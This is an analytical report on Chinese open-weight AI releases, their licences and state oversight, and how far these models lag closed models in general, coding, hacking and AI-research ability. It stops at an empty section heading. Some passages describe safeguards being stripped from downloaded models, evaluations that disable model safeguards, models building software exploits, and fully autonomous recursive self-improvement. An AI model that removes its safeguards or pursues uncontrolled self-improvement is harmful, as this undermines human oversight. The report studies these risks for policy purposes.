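# Chinese open-weight AI and whether releases would continue near automated AI research

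## Open weights, the Chinese developers and the question of research automation

Developers of open-weight AI models publish the trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone can download and run the models. Since the start of 2025, Chinese companies have released many of the most capable open-weight models. The leading American developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, sell access to their best models but do not publish the weights. Chinese officials have praised open releases, and the state has so far allowed them. It is much less clear whether they would continue once models can do the work of AI researchers, because a company that published such a model would give its competitors and its government's rivals a means of building better ones.

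### Weights and what a downloader can do with them

Training a language model means gradually adjusting billions of numbers to improve its predictions. The finished numbers are the weights. In *The Open Source AI Definition*, the Open Source Initiative describes them as the learned parameters that overlay a model's architecture to produce an output from a given input. The architecture is the fixed plan of the computation and takes a few pages to describe, and the code for running a model is short. Anyone who has the weights effectively has the model, since they contain most of what a developer pays for in training.

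A closed model stays on its developer's servers. Customers reach it through an app or an API, a paid connection that lets outside software send text to the model and receive text back. The developer sees the requests and can refuse them, suspend the account or change the model at short notice. Some developers let API customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. Customers can also use a model's outputs for distillation, in which, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains, a "student" model learns by imitating the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Neither activity gives the customer a copy of the original model, and the developer can cut off either one.

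Someone who downloads the weights is free of all this. A hospital or a ministry can run the model offline, so that no sensitive records go to an outside company. A researcher can examine the model's internal computations, which an API does not expose and which some interpretability and alignment work requires. Anyone with the weights can also fine-tune the model for any purpose, including removing its safeguards, and share the altered copy. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the Chinese developer Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI, describes these benefits and risks. It adds that fine-tuning on quite ordinary data can weaken a model's safety training even when nobody intends it.

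Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity. Tse and colleagues conclude that the largest models are therefore mainly open to misuse by well-resourced actors. A small user can still rent such a model from any cloud company that has downloaded it, but the company can then monitor use and refuse requests, as an API provider can. Only large firms, well-funded laboratories and states have the computing power to run these models with full independence.

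A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, but it cannot recall them afterwards. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) points out that even if a site such as Hugging Face, the main public library of models, takes the weights down, people who already have them can share them by other routes. The French company Mistral first distributed one of its models over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central server to switch off. Open release also makes safeguards harder to repair. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* contrasts a closed laboratory, which can patch a model after someone finds a way round its safeguards, with Z.ai, which can guard its own hosted service but cannot control copies on other people's hardware.

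This point can be overstated. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open-Weight Models* argues that a ban would reach the hosting platforms and the big cloud companies, and that ordinary businesses would avoid an outlawed model as they avoid the rest of the dark web. That seems right, but the article also concedes that American law cannot easily reach offshore facilities. Beijing would likewise struggle to reach a foreign laboratory or intelligence agency that had saved a copy on the first day. A government can effectively keep a model from such recipients only before publication. It can decide afresh with each new model, however, so allowing many past releases does not commit it to allowing the next.

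### Open weights, open source and licences

Chinese officials and companies usually speak of open source, *kaiyuan*, and use the word both for open-weight release and for older and wider forms of sharing code and technology. Most of these models are not open source in the stricter sense used by the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software. It applies the term to an AI system only if the developer also supplies the training code and information about the training data. According to a participant quoted by InfoQ (2024), that information must let a skilled person build a substantially equivalent system, though the developer need not hand over all of the data. Tse and colleagues accept that most frontier models (the most capable at a given date) that people call open source are only open-weight, because they lack the training pipeline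 and datasets. Some releases go further. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes its model, which is for mathematics and online search, as fully open.

A company that publishes only a model's weights lets others use the model but keeps back much of what is needed to build the next one. This is an important protection for developers today. It would protect them less if the published model were good at AI research, because recipients could use it to work out what the company had withheld.

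Several Chinese developers have adopted the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter, redistribute and sell the work so long as the copyright notice stays with it. Other licences carry restrictions. Meta requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission to use its Llama models, and Moonshot added a clause to the MIT terms for its Kimi K2 model that requires very large commercial users to display the model's name. Such terms matter to businesses, which can be sued, but they do little to restrain a foreign military or a laboratory that uses a model privately and never says so. A licence clause would therefore be a weak way for Beijing to keep a particular model from a particular rival.

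### The developers

DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, grew out of the quantitative hedge fund High-Flyer, and its open-weight reasoning model of January 2025 first drew wide attention abroad to Chinese models. Moonshot AI is a Beijing start-up that makes the Kimi models. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, came out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM series. It worked on the risk framework with Concordia AI, and so is one of the few developers to have written at length about the dangers of releasing its own models with open weights. MiniMax, in Shanghai, develops both models and consumer applications.

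The remaining developers are much larger companies with other businesses to support. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud-computing group, publishes Qwen, a family of models in many sizes that developers around the world build on. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, runs the popular Doubao assistant and has kept its main models closed. Baidu, the search company, makes the Ernie models and argued publicly for closed development before it began to publish weights in 2025. The Chinese developers therefore have no single policy, and a start-up seeking recognition has different things to gain from giving a model away than a platform company with hundreds of millions of users.

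### The state bodies

The term "party-state" refers to the Chinese Communist Party and the government bodies it directs. The Party leadership, meaning Xi Jinping and the Politburo with its Standing Committee, sets the general line and would presumably decide a question as large as this one. Several bodies below it are each responsible for part of the subject. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which is also an office of the Party, polices online content, and companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public must file their models with it. The Ministry of Commerce administers export controls. Together with the Ministry of Science and Technology, which funds and directs research, it keeps the export catalogue, a list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees the software, chip and telecommunications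 industries and wants firms to adopt AI. The National Development and Reform Commission, the planning ministry, steers large investments and leads the security review of foreign ones.

These bodies need not want the same thing. A ministry that promotes industry sees wide adoption as success, while an export-control office may see the same downloads as a leak. Tan (2026), in *China wants the world to use its AI*, describes two competing objectives in Beijing: keeping the most valuable technologies under control and making Chinese technology indispensable to other countries. Webster reads the official position in much the same way, as embracing open models while giving equal emphasis to security, with the balance still unsettled. He has no doubt that Beijing could stop a company from publishing weights, by legal or other means, but when it would choose to do so remains an open question.

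### What automating AI research means

"Research automation" is a matter of degree. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) uses the term for everything from using AI to generate hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers that carry out every stage of the work. To find out how far along this range the field has come, the research group Epoch AI divided the work into more than sixty tasks in *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026). The tasks fall into six categories: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Epoch AI rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement.

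The question of release requires distinguishing only three levels of research automation. At the lowest, AI *assists researchers* by speeding up parts of a task or doing large pieces of it under close direction (ratings of 2 and 3 on Epoch AI's scale). At the next, AI *replaces most of their tasks*, completing most of the work from a high-level request while people choose the goals, correct the course and approve the results (a rating of 4 across most of the list). At the highest, AI *runs the whole cycle*, from choosing problems to training a successor. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this recursive self-improvement and defines it as a system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously.

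By late 2026, AI systems at the leading closed developers did more than assist researchers but had not replaced them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that its Claude models "lead" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, but are not fully autonomous in any part of it that the company measures. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028.

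These figures depend on someone's judgement of who led what, and Epoch AI calls its own ratings quite subjective. The figures also hide much variation. Nine contributors to ZGCM-1 rated AI's autonomy in eleven kinds of work on a five-level scale of their own. Their ratings ranged from the second level to the fourth, and the team concluded that no single level described the whole workflow. A government that wanted to restrict models "able to automate AI research" would therefore have trouble determining when the first one had appeared.

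Pistillo and colleagues also regard the handover of research to AI as complete only when AI agents have both the capability and the authority to do the work, review it and make the decisions. Releasing a model's weights transfers only the capability. The original developer may require a person to approve every large training run, but a recipient may drop that requirement.

Unlike a chatbot, a model that can take over most of a researcher's tasks gives every recipient with enough hardware the capacity to make better models, and those recipients include the publisher's commercial competitors and foreign governments. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that once AI reaches expert level in AI research at running costs like today's, a single leading developer's computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions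 of top researchers, where such companies now employ thousands. Since the benefit grows with the hardware, and American controls limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy, some foreign recipients could run a Chinese model on a larger scale than the company that made it. Experiments also need computing power, and Chan and colleagues find mixed evidence on whether a shortage of it would hold back progress. If it did not, even a modest lead might grow into a decisive one, which gives whoever is ahead a reason to keep the weights private. They also observe that the spread of capabilities could help preserve checks on power, and a state that expected to come second might see that as a reason to publish.

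### Dividing the question

Whether releases would continue depends on whether the developer wants to publish and whether the state permits publication, attaches conditions to it, forbids it or requires it. The state may permit publication simply by saying nothing. Its conditions could include a security test beforehand, an export licence, a delay, or the publication of a weaker version in place of the best one. Requiring publication would mean ordering an unwilling company to publish, not just encouraging it, however strongly.

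A company's decision about whether to release a model is easily mistaken for the state's. A company may keep its best model closed because it hopes to sell access, without any involvement from the state. Steady releases are evidence that companies saw an advantage and that officials did not object, but not that officials would have compelled a reluctant company to release. The state's preference becomes visible only when it differs from the company's, and the two have mostly wanted the same thing for the models published so far.

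No developer in any country has offered for download a model that runs the whole research cycle, so no government has yet had to decide whether to allow such a release. All the evidence about what Beijing would do is therefore indirect. It comes from the treatment of weaker models and other technologies, from laws and speeches written without this decision in mind, and from outsiders' forecasts. Webster, for example, infers from the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials did not consider the open distribution of those three models an unacceptable risk, but he still has to ask what might change their minds about a later model.

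## What Chinese developers have released and what they have kept closed

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 through its API and published the weights on 20 January 2025. Chinese companies have steadily released large open-weight models since then. By November 2026, the largest open-weight model from any country was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026). Over the same period, several Chinese companies kept strong models closed, and Alibaba changed its release practice.

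### The main releases since R1

Most of these systems are mixture-of-experts models, which use only a small part of their parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word). Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them per token, according to its model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. The sizes below are total parameter counts, in billions (B) or trillions (T), because the total determines how much memory a user needs. The delay is the time between the first customers' access and the publication of the weights.

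| Developer | Model | First available | Size | Licence | Weights | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1 | Jan 2025 | 671B | MIT | Released | None |
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro, V4-Flash | Apr 2026 | 1.6T, 284B | MIT | Released | None |
| DeepSeek | V4.1-Flash | Sept 2026 | 552B | MIT | Released | None |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 | Jul 2025 | 1T | MIT plus a display clause | Released | None |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | Jul 2026 | 2.8T | Kimi K3 License | Released | Under 4 weeks |
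| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Oct 2026 | About 3T | – | Released | About 12 days |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | Jun 2026 | 753B | MIT | Released | 3 days |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | Aug 2026 | 753B | – | Held back at launch for safety tests | – |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Max | Sept 2025 | Over 1T | – | Withheld | – |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.5 | Feb 2026 | 397B | Apache 2.0 | Released | None |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8-Max | Aug 2026 | 2.4T | Undecided at launch | Text-only version released | About a week |
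| MiniMax | M2 | Oct 2025 | 230B | MIT | Released | None |
| Baidu | Ernie 4.5 | Mar 2025 | Up to 424B | Apache 2.0 | Released | 15 weeks |
| Baidu | Ernie 5.0 | Nov 2025 | 2.4T | – | Withheld at launch | – |
| ByteDance | Seed-OSS | Aug 2025 | 36B | Apache 2.0 | Released | None |
| ByteDance | Seed 2.0 Pro | Feb 2026 | Undisclosed | – | Withheld | – |

The largest Chinese open-weight model grew about fourfold in eighteen months, from R1 to Kimi K3. DeepSeek previewed V4 in April 2026, and the software developer Simon Willison judged the Pro version to be the largest open-weight model anywhere (*DeepSeek V4*, 2026). K3 overtook it three months later. Smaller updates came in between. Moonshot added reasoning to K2 in November 2025 and image input in January 2026 (Willison, *Kimi K2.5*, 2026). MiniMax had released M2.1 by the end of 2025, and it released M2.5 on 12 February 2026 (Raschka, *A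 Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, 2026).

Companies better known for other products now release strong open models too. On 20 October 2026, the top open model in the testing firm Artificial Analysis's ranking was MiMo-V2.6-Pro, made by the phone and car manufacturer Xiaomi (Brand and Lambert, 2026, *Latest open artifacts (#25)*). A change of policy at DeepSeek or Moonshot alone would therefore no longer end the supply of such models, though an instruction from the Chinese government could still apply to all the developers at once.

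Some developers also publish tools that help others train or run models. With K3, Moonshot released a technical report and three pieces of its training infrastructure, MoonEP, FlashKDA and AgentEnv (Lv 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). Xiaomi published some of the environments in which it trained MiMo by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. In October DeepSeek released DeepInfer, its in-house software for running its models efficiently. Brand and Lambert considered this one of the bigger open-source AI releases in months because leading laboratories normally keep such software private. Automated research would require enormous amounts of model output, so software that makes output cheaper could help a rival laboratory a good deal, perhaps as much as a modest improvement in the model would.

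### Whether developers hold back their best models

Webster writes that American companies keep even their older models closed while China "apparently shares its best with everyone". A more sceptical view is that Chinese companies release the weights of their smaller models as advertising and sell access to their best one. Each description fits some developers.

ByteDance is the clearest example for sceptics who doubt that Chinese developers would keep releasing their models. In August 2025 it released Seed-OSS, a 36-billion-parameter language model that a well-equipped small laboratory can run, but it has kept the large models behind its Doubao assistant closed. Seed 2.0 Pro, its February 2026 flagship, was available only through ByteDance's own services.

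Baidu, long an advocate of closed models, moved towards openness in 2025 and then partly back. In February 2025, a few weeks after R1 appeared, it said it would open Ernie 4.5, and it published the weights on 30 June, fifteen weeks after customers first got access. It launched the much larger Ernie 5.0 that November but did not release the weights. It has continued to release more specialised models. Hugging Face's *Architectural Choices in China's Open-Source AI Ecosystem* mentions Qianfan-VL, an open Baidu model for images and text that was trained, according to its documentation, on more than 5,000 of Baidu's own Kunlun chips.

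Alibaba used to take much the same approach as ByteDance, but released more. It released the weights of Qwen models in many sizes, including some large ones, but sold its top "Max" models (Qwen2.5-Max, Qwen3-Max and, in 2026, Qwen3.7-Max) only through its cloud. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* confirms that Qwen3.8-Max was the first Max-tier model anyone could download. Alibaba opened it to API customers on 3 August 2026 and promised the weights for the following week, but had not yet chosen a licence, as noze reported in *Qwen3.8-Max* (2026). The weights arrived on schedule.

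The downloadable version of Qwen3.8-Max lacks some features of the version Alibaba sells. According to the model card from Alibaba's Qwen team, the published weights handle only text and always reason before answering. The hosted version also accepts images, lets the user switch reasoning off, and comes with built-in tools. These omissions matter less for AI research than for a business that wants to process scanned invoices, because research consists largely of reading papers, writing code and interpreting results, although papers often present evidence in charts. Qwen3.8-Max beats Qwen3.7-Max on every benchmark in the card for which both models have scores, so Alibaba has published the core of a model stronger than the one it kept closed a generation earlier.

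DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax normally release their flagship models with open weights, so the sceptical claim is mostly wrong about them. V4.1-Flash was the best model DeepSeek sold when it came out, and anybody could download it, although it is the smallest in a new family and the larger V4.1-Pro had not yet launched. DeepSeek (2026) reports that V4.1-Flash outperforms the older and much larger V4-Pro, by enough that the company began sending V4-Pro customers' requests to the new model in September.

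This comparison covers only models that a company has put on sale. A developer might also have a stronger model that is unfinished or too expensive to serve, and use it for its own research without telling anyone. The published record cannot rule this out for any company. Once models speed up research, this kind of withholding would matter more than any other.

### Delays and changes before publication

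DeepSeek usually publishes weights at launch, but in August 2026 it at first offered an updated V4 Pro only through the API. Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)*, found no announcement and did not know whether the weights would follow, then added an update when they appeared on Hugging Face. According to LatestLY, Z.ai gave GLM-5.2 to subscribers of its coding service on 13 June 2026 and released it publicly on 16 June.

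Moonshot now waits longer to publish a model's weights and announces the date in advance. It promised K3's weights in early or mid July and published them on 27 July. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced the next model's launch on the company's app and API on 23 October, with weights to follow by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed their release on 5 November. For about twelve days, Moonshot was the only company that could sell the model. Neither K2 nor R1 had such an interval in 2025, so the practice seems to have grown as the models became more valuable.

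Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights for a different reason. When it announced the model on 14 August 2026, the company said that GLM-5.3 had become better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities and needed safety testing before the weights were released (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). New models now replace old ones so quickly that even a short delay matters. Willison (2026) was testing GLM-5.4 by 23 November, so a two-month delay would have taken up most of GLM-5.3's time as Z.ai's best model.

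Moonshot says it cut hacking data from K3.1 Pro before releasing the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Nobody outside the company can easily check how much hacking skill the model lost, and a capable recipient could try to restore it with further training.

Developers can thus keep releasing the weights of their flagship models while sharing somewhat less with outsiders, or sharing it later. A government could ask for either without ending open release, and the existing gap between API launch and publication of the weights would be a convenient time for an official test. Research ability would be harder to remove than hacking skill, though, because it draws on the same coding and reasoning that customers pay for, so removing it would damage the product.

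### The licences

DeepSeek has consistently used the MIT licence, which appears on its model pages for V4.1-Flash and the October update. Z.ai used the same licence for GLM-5.2 and advertised it as having "no regional limits", according to the model card quoted in SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*.

Moonshot's licence terms have become stricter. The display clause in its 2025 K2 licence applied to products with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. Under the K3 licence, a company that sells access to hosted models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if its group revenue exceeds $20 million over twelve months. Willison (2026) quotes both clauses in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* and notes that Moonshot no longer calls the licence a modified MIT licence, although Lv's report still did. Brand and Lambert see a wider trend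 towards "more bespoke and exclusionary" licences, with DeepSeek as the notable exception.

The K3 clause is aimed at cloud companies that would compete with Moonshot's own API. Seven providers were offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter on the day the weights came out, most of them at Moonshot's price, which suggests that the larger ones had reached agreements with Moonshot beforehand. A laboratory that runs K3 internally to help with its research owes Moonshot nothing under this clause, because it is not selling hosted access.

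### Downloads and derivative models

Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) cites Hugging Face data showing that Chinese models accounted for 41% of the platform's downloads over the previous year, the largest share of any country. By March 2026, according to the same data, users had made more variants of Alibaba's models than of Google's and Meta's combined. People's Daily, citing the industry ministry, puts worldwide downloads of Chinese open models at more than 10 billion. State media had already given that figure in July, so officials are probably repeating a milestone rather than updating a count.

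Ten billion downloads is more than one for every person alive, and most of them plainly do not represent a new user. Hugging Face counts requests for a model's files. A company whose automated tests download a small model again every night adds thirty downloads a month, while a cloud provider that downloads a giant model once and serves it to a hundred thousand customers adds one. Alibaba's page for the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8 has shown a monthly count of 978. *Latest open artifacts (#19)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) tries to correct for this with Relative Adoption Metrics, which compare a model's downloads with those of others in its size class.

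Counts of derivative models come closer to measuring use, because somebody has to alter and upload each one. But many derivatives are only compressed copies or light fine-tunes, and the most serious adaptations may never be uploaded. The display manufacturer BOE built its Blue Whale factory model on Chinese open models, and a company has little reason to upload such a system for competitors to copy. Some substantial adaptations are public, such as Qwen-SEA-LION-v4, a model for Southeast Asian languages that the national programme AI Singapore developed with Alibaba.

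Tokens processed would be an even better measure, but only part of the traffic is visible. People's Daily reports that Chinese models handled 119.1 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the week of 9 to 15 November and had led the platform for 29 weeks. That is about 17 trillion a day, roughly 3% of the 500 trillion the same article reports for daily use within China. OpenRouter's customers are also mostly developers who shop around on price and are not typical of businesses in general.

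These figures support the view that foreign developers rely on Chinese open models, so Beijing has something to lose by stopping releases. They are much weaker evidence of reliance on the very largest models. If small and medium-sized models account for most of the downloads and variants, as seems likely, the state could restrict the few most capable models and keep most of the adoption that officials cite.

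### Releases from behind the closed frontier

Chinese companies have kept releasing larger models even as the government has begun to propose limits on exporting them. On 16 October 2026, two ministries published a draft that could restrict exports of models with 2 trillion parameters or more, a size that K3 and Qwen3.8-Max both exceed, as Chan (2026) reported in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights about three weeks later. The draft is not binding, but a worried company might have waited for the final text.

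Every one of these releases trailed the best closed models in overall capability. K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis' index when its weights appeared, after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Observers disagree about whether the gap is shrinking. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, relay a finding by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation that the gap between open models and the American frontier had widened by May 2026. In July, Shen (2026) wrote in the *South China Morning Post* that recent Chinese models, including GLM-5.2, had narrowed it significantly. Chinese models sometimes beat American ones on individual tests. By Moonshot's figures, K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one set of coding tasks and narrowly lost to Claude Opus 5.5.

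Releasing a model that trails the best American ones does China little harm in its competition with the United States. When K3 came out, OpenAI and Anthropic could study its design and perhaps borrow some techniques, but they already had stronger models for their own research. Companies, universities and governments without a frontier model gained most, and Chinese officials have been glad to supply them. If a Chinese developer reached the frontier in AI research and published the weights, American laboratories would for the first time receive a better research tool than any they had built. The releases so far are little evidence of whether Beijing would accept that.

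## How close Chinese open models are to automating AI research

By early December 2026, no Chinese open-weight model had matched the best closed models overall, but the strongest Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was only about three months behind on one general index. Most other measurements from 2026 put the lag at four to eight months, and almost all of them cover general ability, programming or hacking. Far fewer tests measure AI research directly. On the nearest substitutes, K3.1 Pro ranges from slightly ahead of the leading American models to far behind them.

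### The lag behind closed models

Researchers usually measure the lag by scoring models on a common scale and finding how much earlier a closed model first reached an open model's score. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this with an Artificial Analysis index that allows comparison over several years. When K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November, its score was one that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December no stronger open model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Because the lag grows daily until the next release, a lag measured on release day is the shortest that users of open models will see.

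Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score for comparing models. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports an average lag of four months since January, compared with three months in Epoch's October 2025 analysis.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also estimates an overall ability score for each model from its results on many tasks. An extra 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. CAISI (2026) applied this method to DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) followed in July. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measured only hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Barry did the same for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

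| Open models | Ability measured | Source | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Nov 2026) | General | Raschka | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December |
| Kimi K3 (Jul 2026) | General | Raschka | 95 days at release |
| Best open models, from Jan 2026 | General | Edwards and Emberson | 4 months on average |
| GLM-5.2 (Jun 2026) | General | CAISI | About 6 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (Apr 2026) | General | CAISI | About 8 months |
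| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | UK AISI | 4 to 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 (Aug 2026) | Hacking | Barry | 6 to 7 months |

Some estimates fall outside this range. After K3 appeared in July, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) cited analysts who spoke of a lag of "weeks". In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned that the lag could reach nine months because of American chip controls and a crackdown on distillation. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four.

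### Why the estimates differ

How far GLM-5.2 trails GPT-5.5 depends heavily on the test. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 two software engineering tests. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real problems from well-known code repositories, it scored 75%, six points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, it scored 42% against GPT-5.5's 78%. Z.ai had placed its model between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own test.

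One likely reason is that developers can train towards a public test, either deliberately or because the answers ended up in the training data. But PortBench is also harder, so strong models have more room to outscore weaker ones. At the other extreme, GLM-5.2 and every American model in the comparison scored 97% or more on a set of competition mathematics problems, so those scores show almost nothing about the gap.

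Developers also choose which results to publish. Moonshot reported 35 benchmarks for K3, and the model beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and the stronger Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Independent indices have a different problem, because their contents change. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so no fixed set can measure the gap fairly over several years. Artificial Analysis gave K3 a score of 57 on its main index in July. By October the score had fallen to 44, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). Artificial Analysis had presumably moved to harder tests.

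Even on one index, the method of converting points to months can nearly double the estimated lag. Epoch AI's four-month figure corresponds to an average gap of 8 points. The closed frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, and at that rate 8 points would take about seven months. A new closed model can add several points to the gap on the day it is released, while the lag in months can grow by only a day. Small errors in a score can also change the estimated lag. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, between GPT-5 (150.0, from August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, from November 2025). A two-point difference would change its lag from about eight months to about five.

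None of these figures includes the cost of running the model. One long attempt at a simulated network attack cost UK AISI about $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. K3 came second on a private Artificial Analysis test of office work, but it cost more to run than Opus 4.8 and took nearly an hour per task. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, points out that Moonshot's scores come from the model's maximum-effort setting, which typically uses many more tokens than its American rivals, and guesses that K3 was really about six months behind. A laboratory that wants to run thousands of automated experiments may care as much about the cost of each finished task as about a model's best score.

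### What the hacking tests add

The most detailed government tests of Chinese models concern hacking. They are somewhat relevant to research automation, because a model that attacks a network must write code, respond to failures and follow a plan over many steps, as it would have to in a long experiment. But UK AISI warns that its results do not support inferences about other abilities.

The two governments' institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested K3 together in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot published the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two main tests. In ExploitBench, a model receives one of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and tries to build an exploit, meaning code that turns the flaw into an attack. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never achieved the most serious result, the ability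 to run arbitrary code on the target, while the best models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The other test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models between steps 28 and 29. K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, and the two most reliable closed models did so six and seven times. The institutes ran only a selection of their usual tests, and they switched off some of the American models' safeguards to compare maximum ability. UK AISI notes that when a model stalls partway through, it may lack the hacking skill for that step or be unable to sustain a long plan. Only the second weakness would clearly limit the model in research too.

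The gap in exploit-writing narrowed quickly. In July, K3 failed completely at the hardest exploits. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own, as Claude Mythos Preview had first done five months earlier. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. The average lag can therefore be a poor guide to the lag in a particular skill.

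### Tests closest to AI research

There appear to be no public late-2026 scores that compare a leading Chinese open model with closed models on the same test of machine-learning engineering, replicating AI papers or choosing experiments. The closest available results are for long software projects and scientific computing. Moonshot AI published the comparison below when it launched K3.1 Pro in October, and Franzen reproduced it.

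| Type of work | Test | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific computing | Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 68.1 | 63.3 | 38.1 |
| Multi-step work at a command line | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 58.2 | 66.4 | 65.7 |
| Long programming projects | SWE-Marathon | 42.5 | 46.3 | 51.7 |
| Varied tasks for agents | Agents' Last Exam | 41.8 | 42.6 | 43.2 |

Moonshot AI combined its own results with scores from elsewhere, and the models did not all run under the same conditions. Scores can depend considerably on the software that gives a model its tools and manages its attempts. For K3's coding results in July, Moonshot used its Kimi Code software. Artificial Analysis independently confirmed K3.1 Pro's strong result on Terminal-Bench 4.0, scoring it at 67% and K3 at 13%. There is also outside evidence for Z.ai. KrASIA reported that GLM-5.3 ranked second, behind Claude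 Fable 5, on FrontierSWE, a test of difficult software projects. GLM-5.3 ran inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

The results for science are much weaker. K3.1 Pro trails GPT-6 Astra by 30 points on Terminal-Bench Science. It scored 25% on CritPt, a physics test run by Artificial Analysis, compared with 32% for Opus 5.5. That was only two points higher than K3. So the Chinese models look competitive at the parts of AI research that resemble ordinary programming, such as building and running experiments. They are probably further behind in parts that require scientific judgement, although neither test measures judgement about AI research in particular.

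These scores give no evidence that an open Chinese model could replace researchers. But K3.1 Pro could assist them, which would be valuable to a laboratory without access to the best closed models.

Chinese developers have disclosed little about how far they use their own models to build the next ones. The leading companies do not appear to have published a measured speed-up, or anything like Anthropic's estimate of the share of research that Claude leads. The autonomy ratings from ZGCM-1's contributors do not measure how much time AI saved them. Moonshot AI offers a demonstration in which K3 reproduced a set of known relations in astrophysics. K3 reviewed more than 20 papers, evaluated over 300 models of dense matter, wrote about 3,000 lines of code and found inconsistencies in published formulas. This is real research work, but Moonshot chose the example and did not say how often K3 fails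 at similar tasks. The companies have strong reasons to use their models internally, so the lack of figures is not evidence that they rarely do.

### The dispute over distillation

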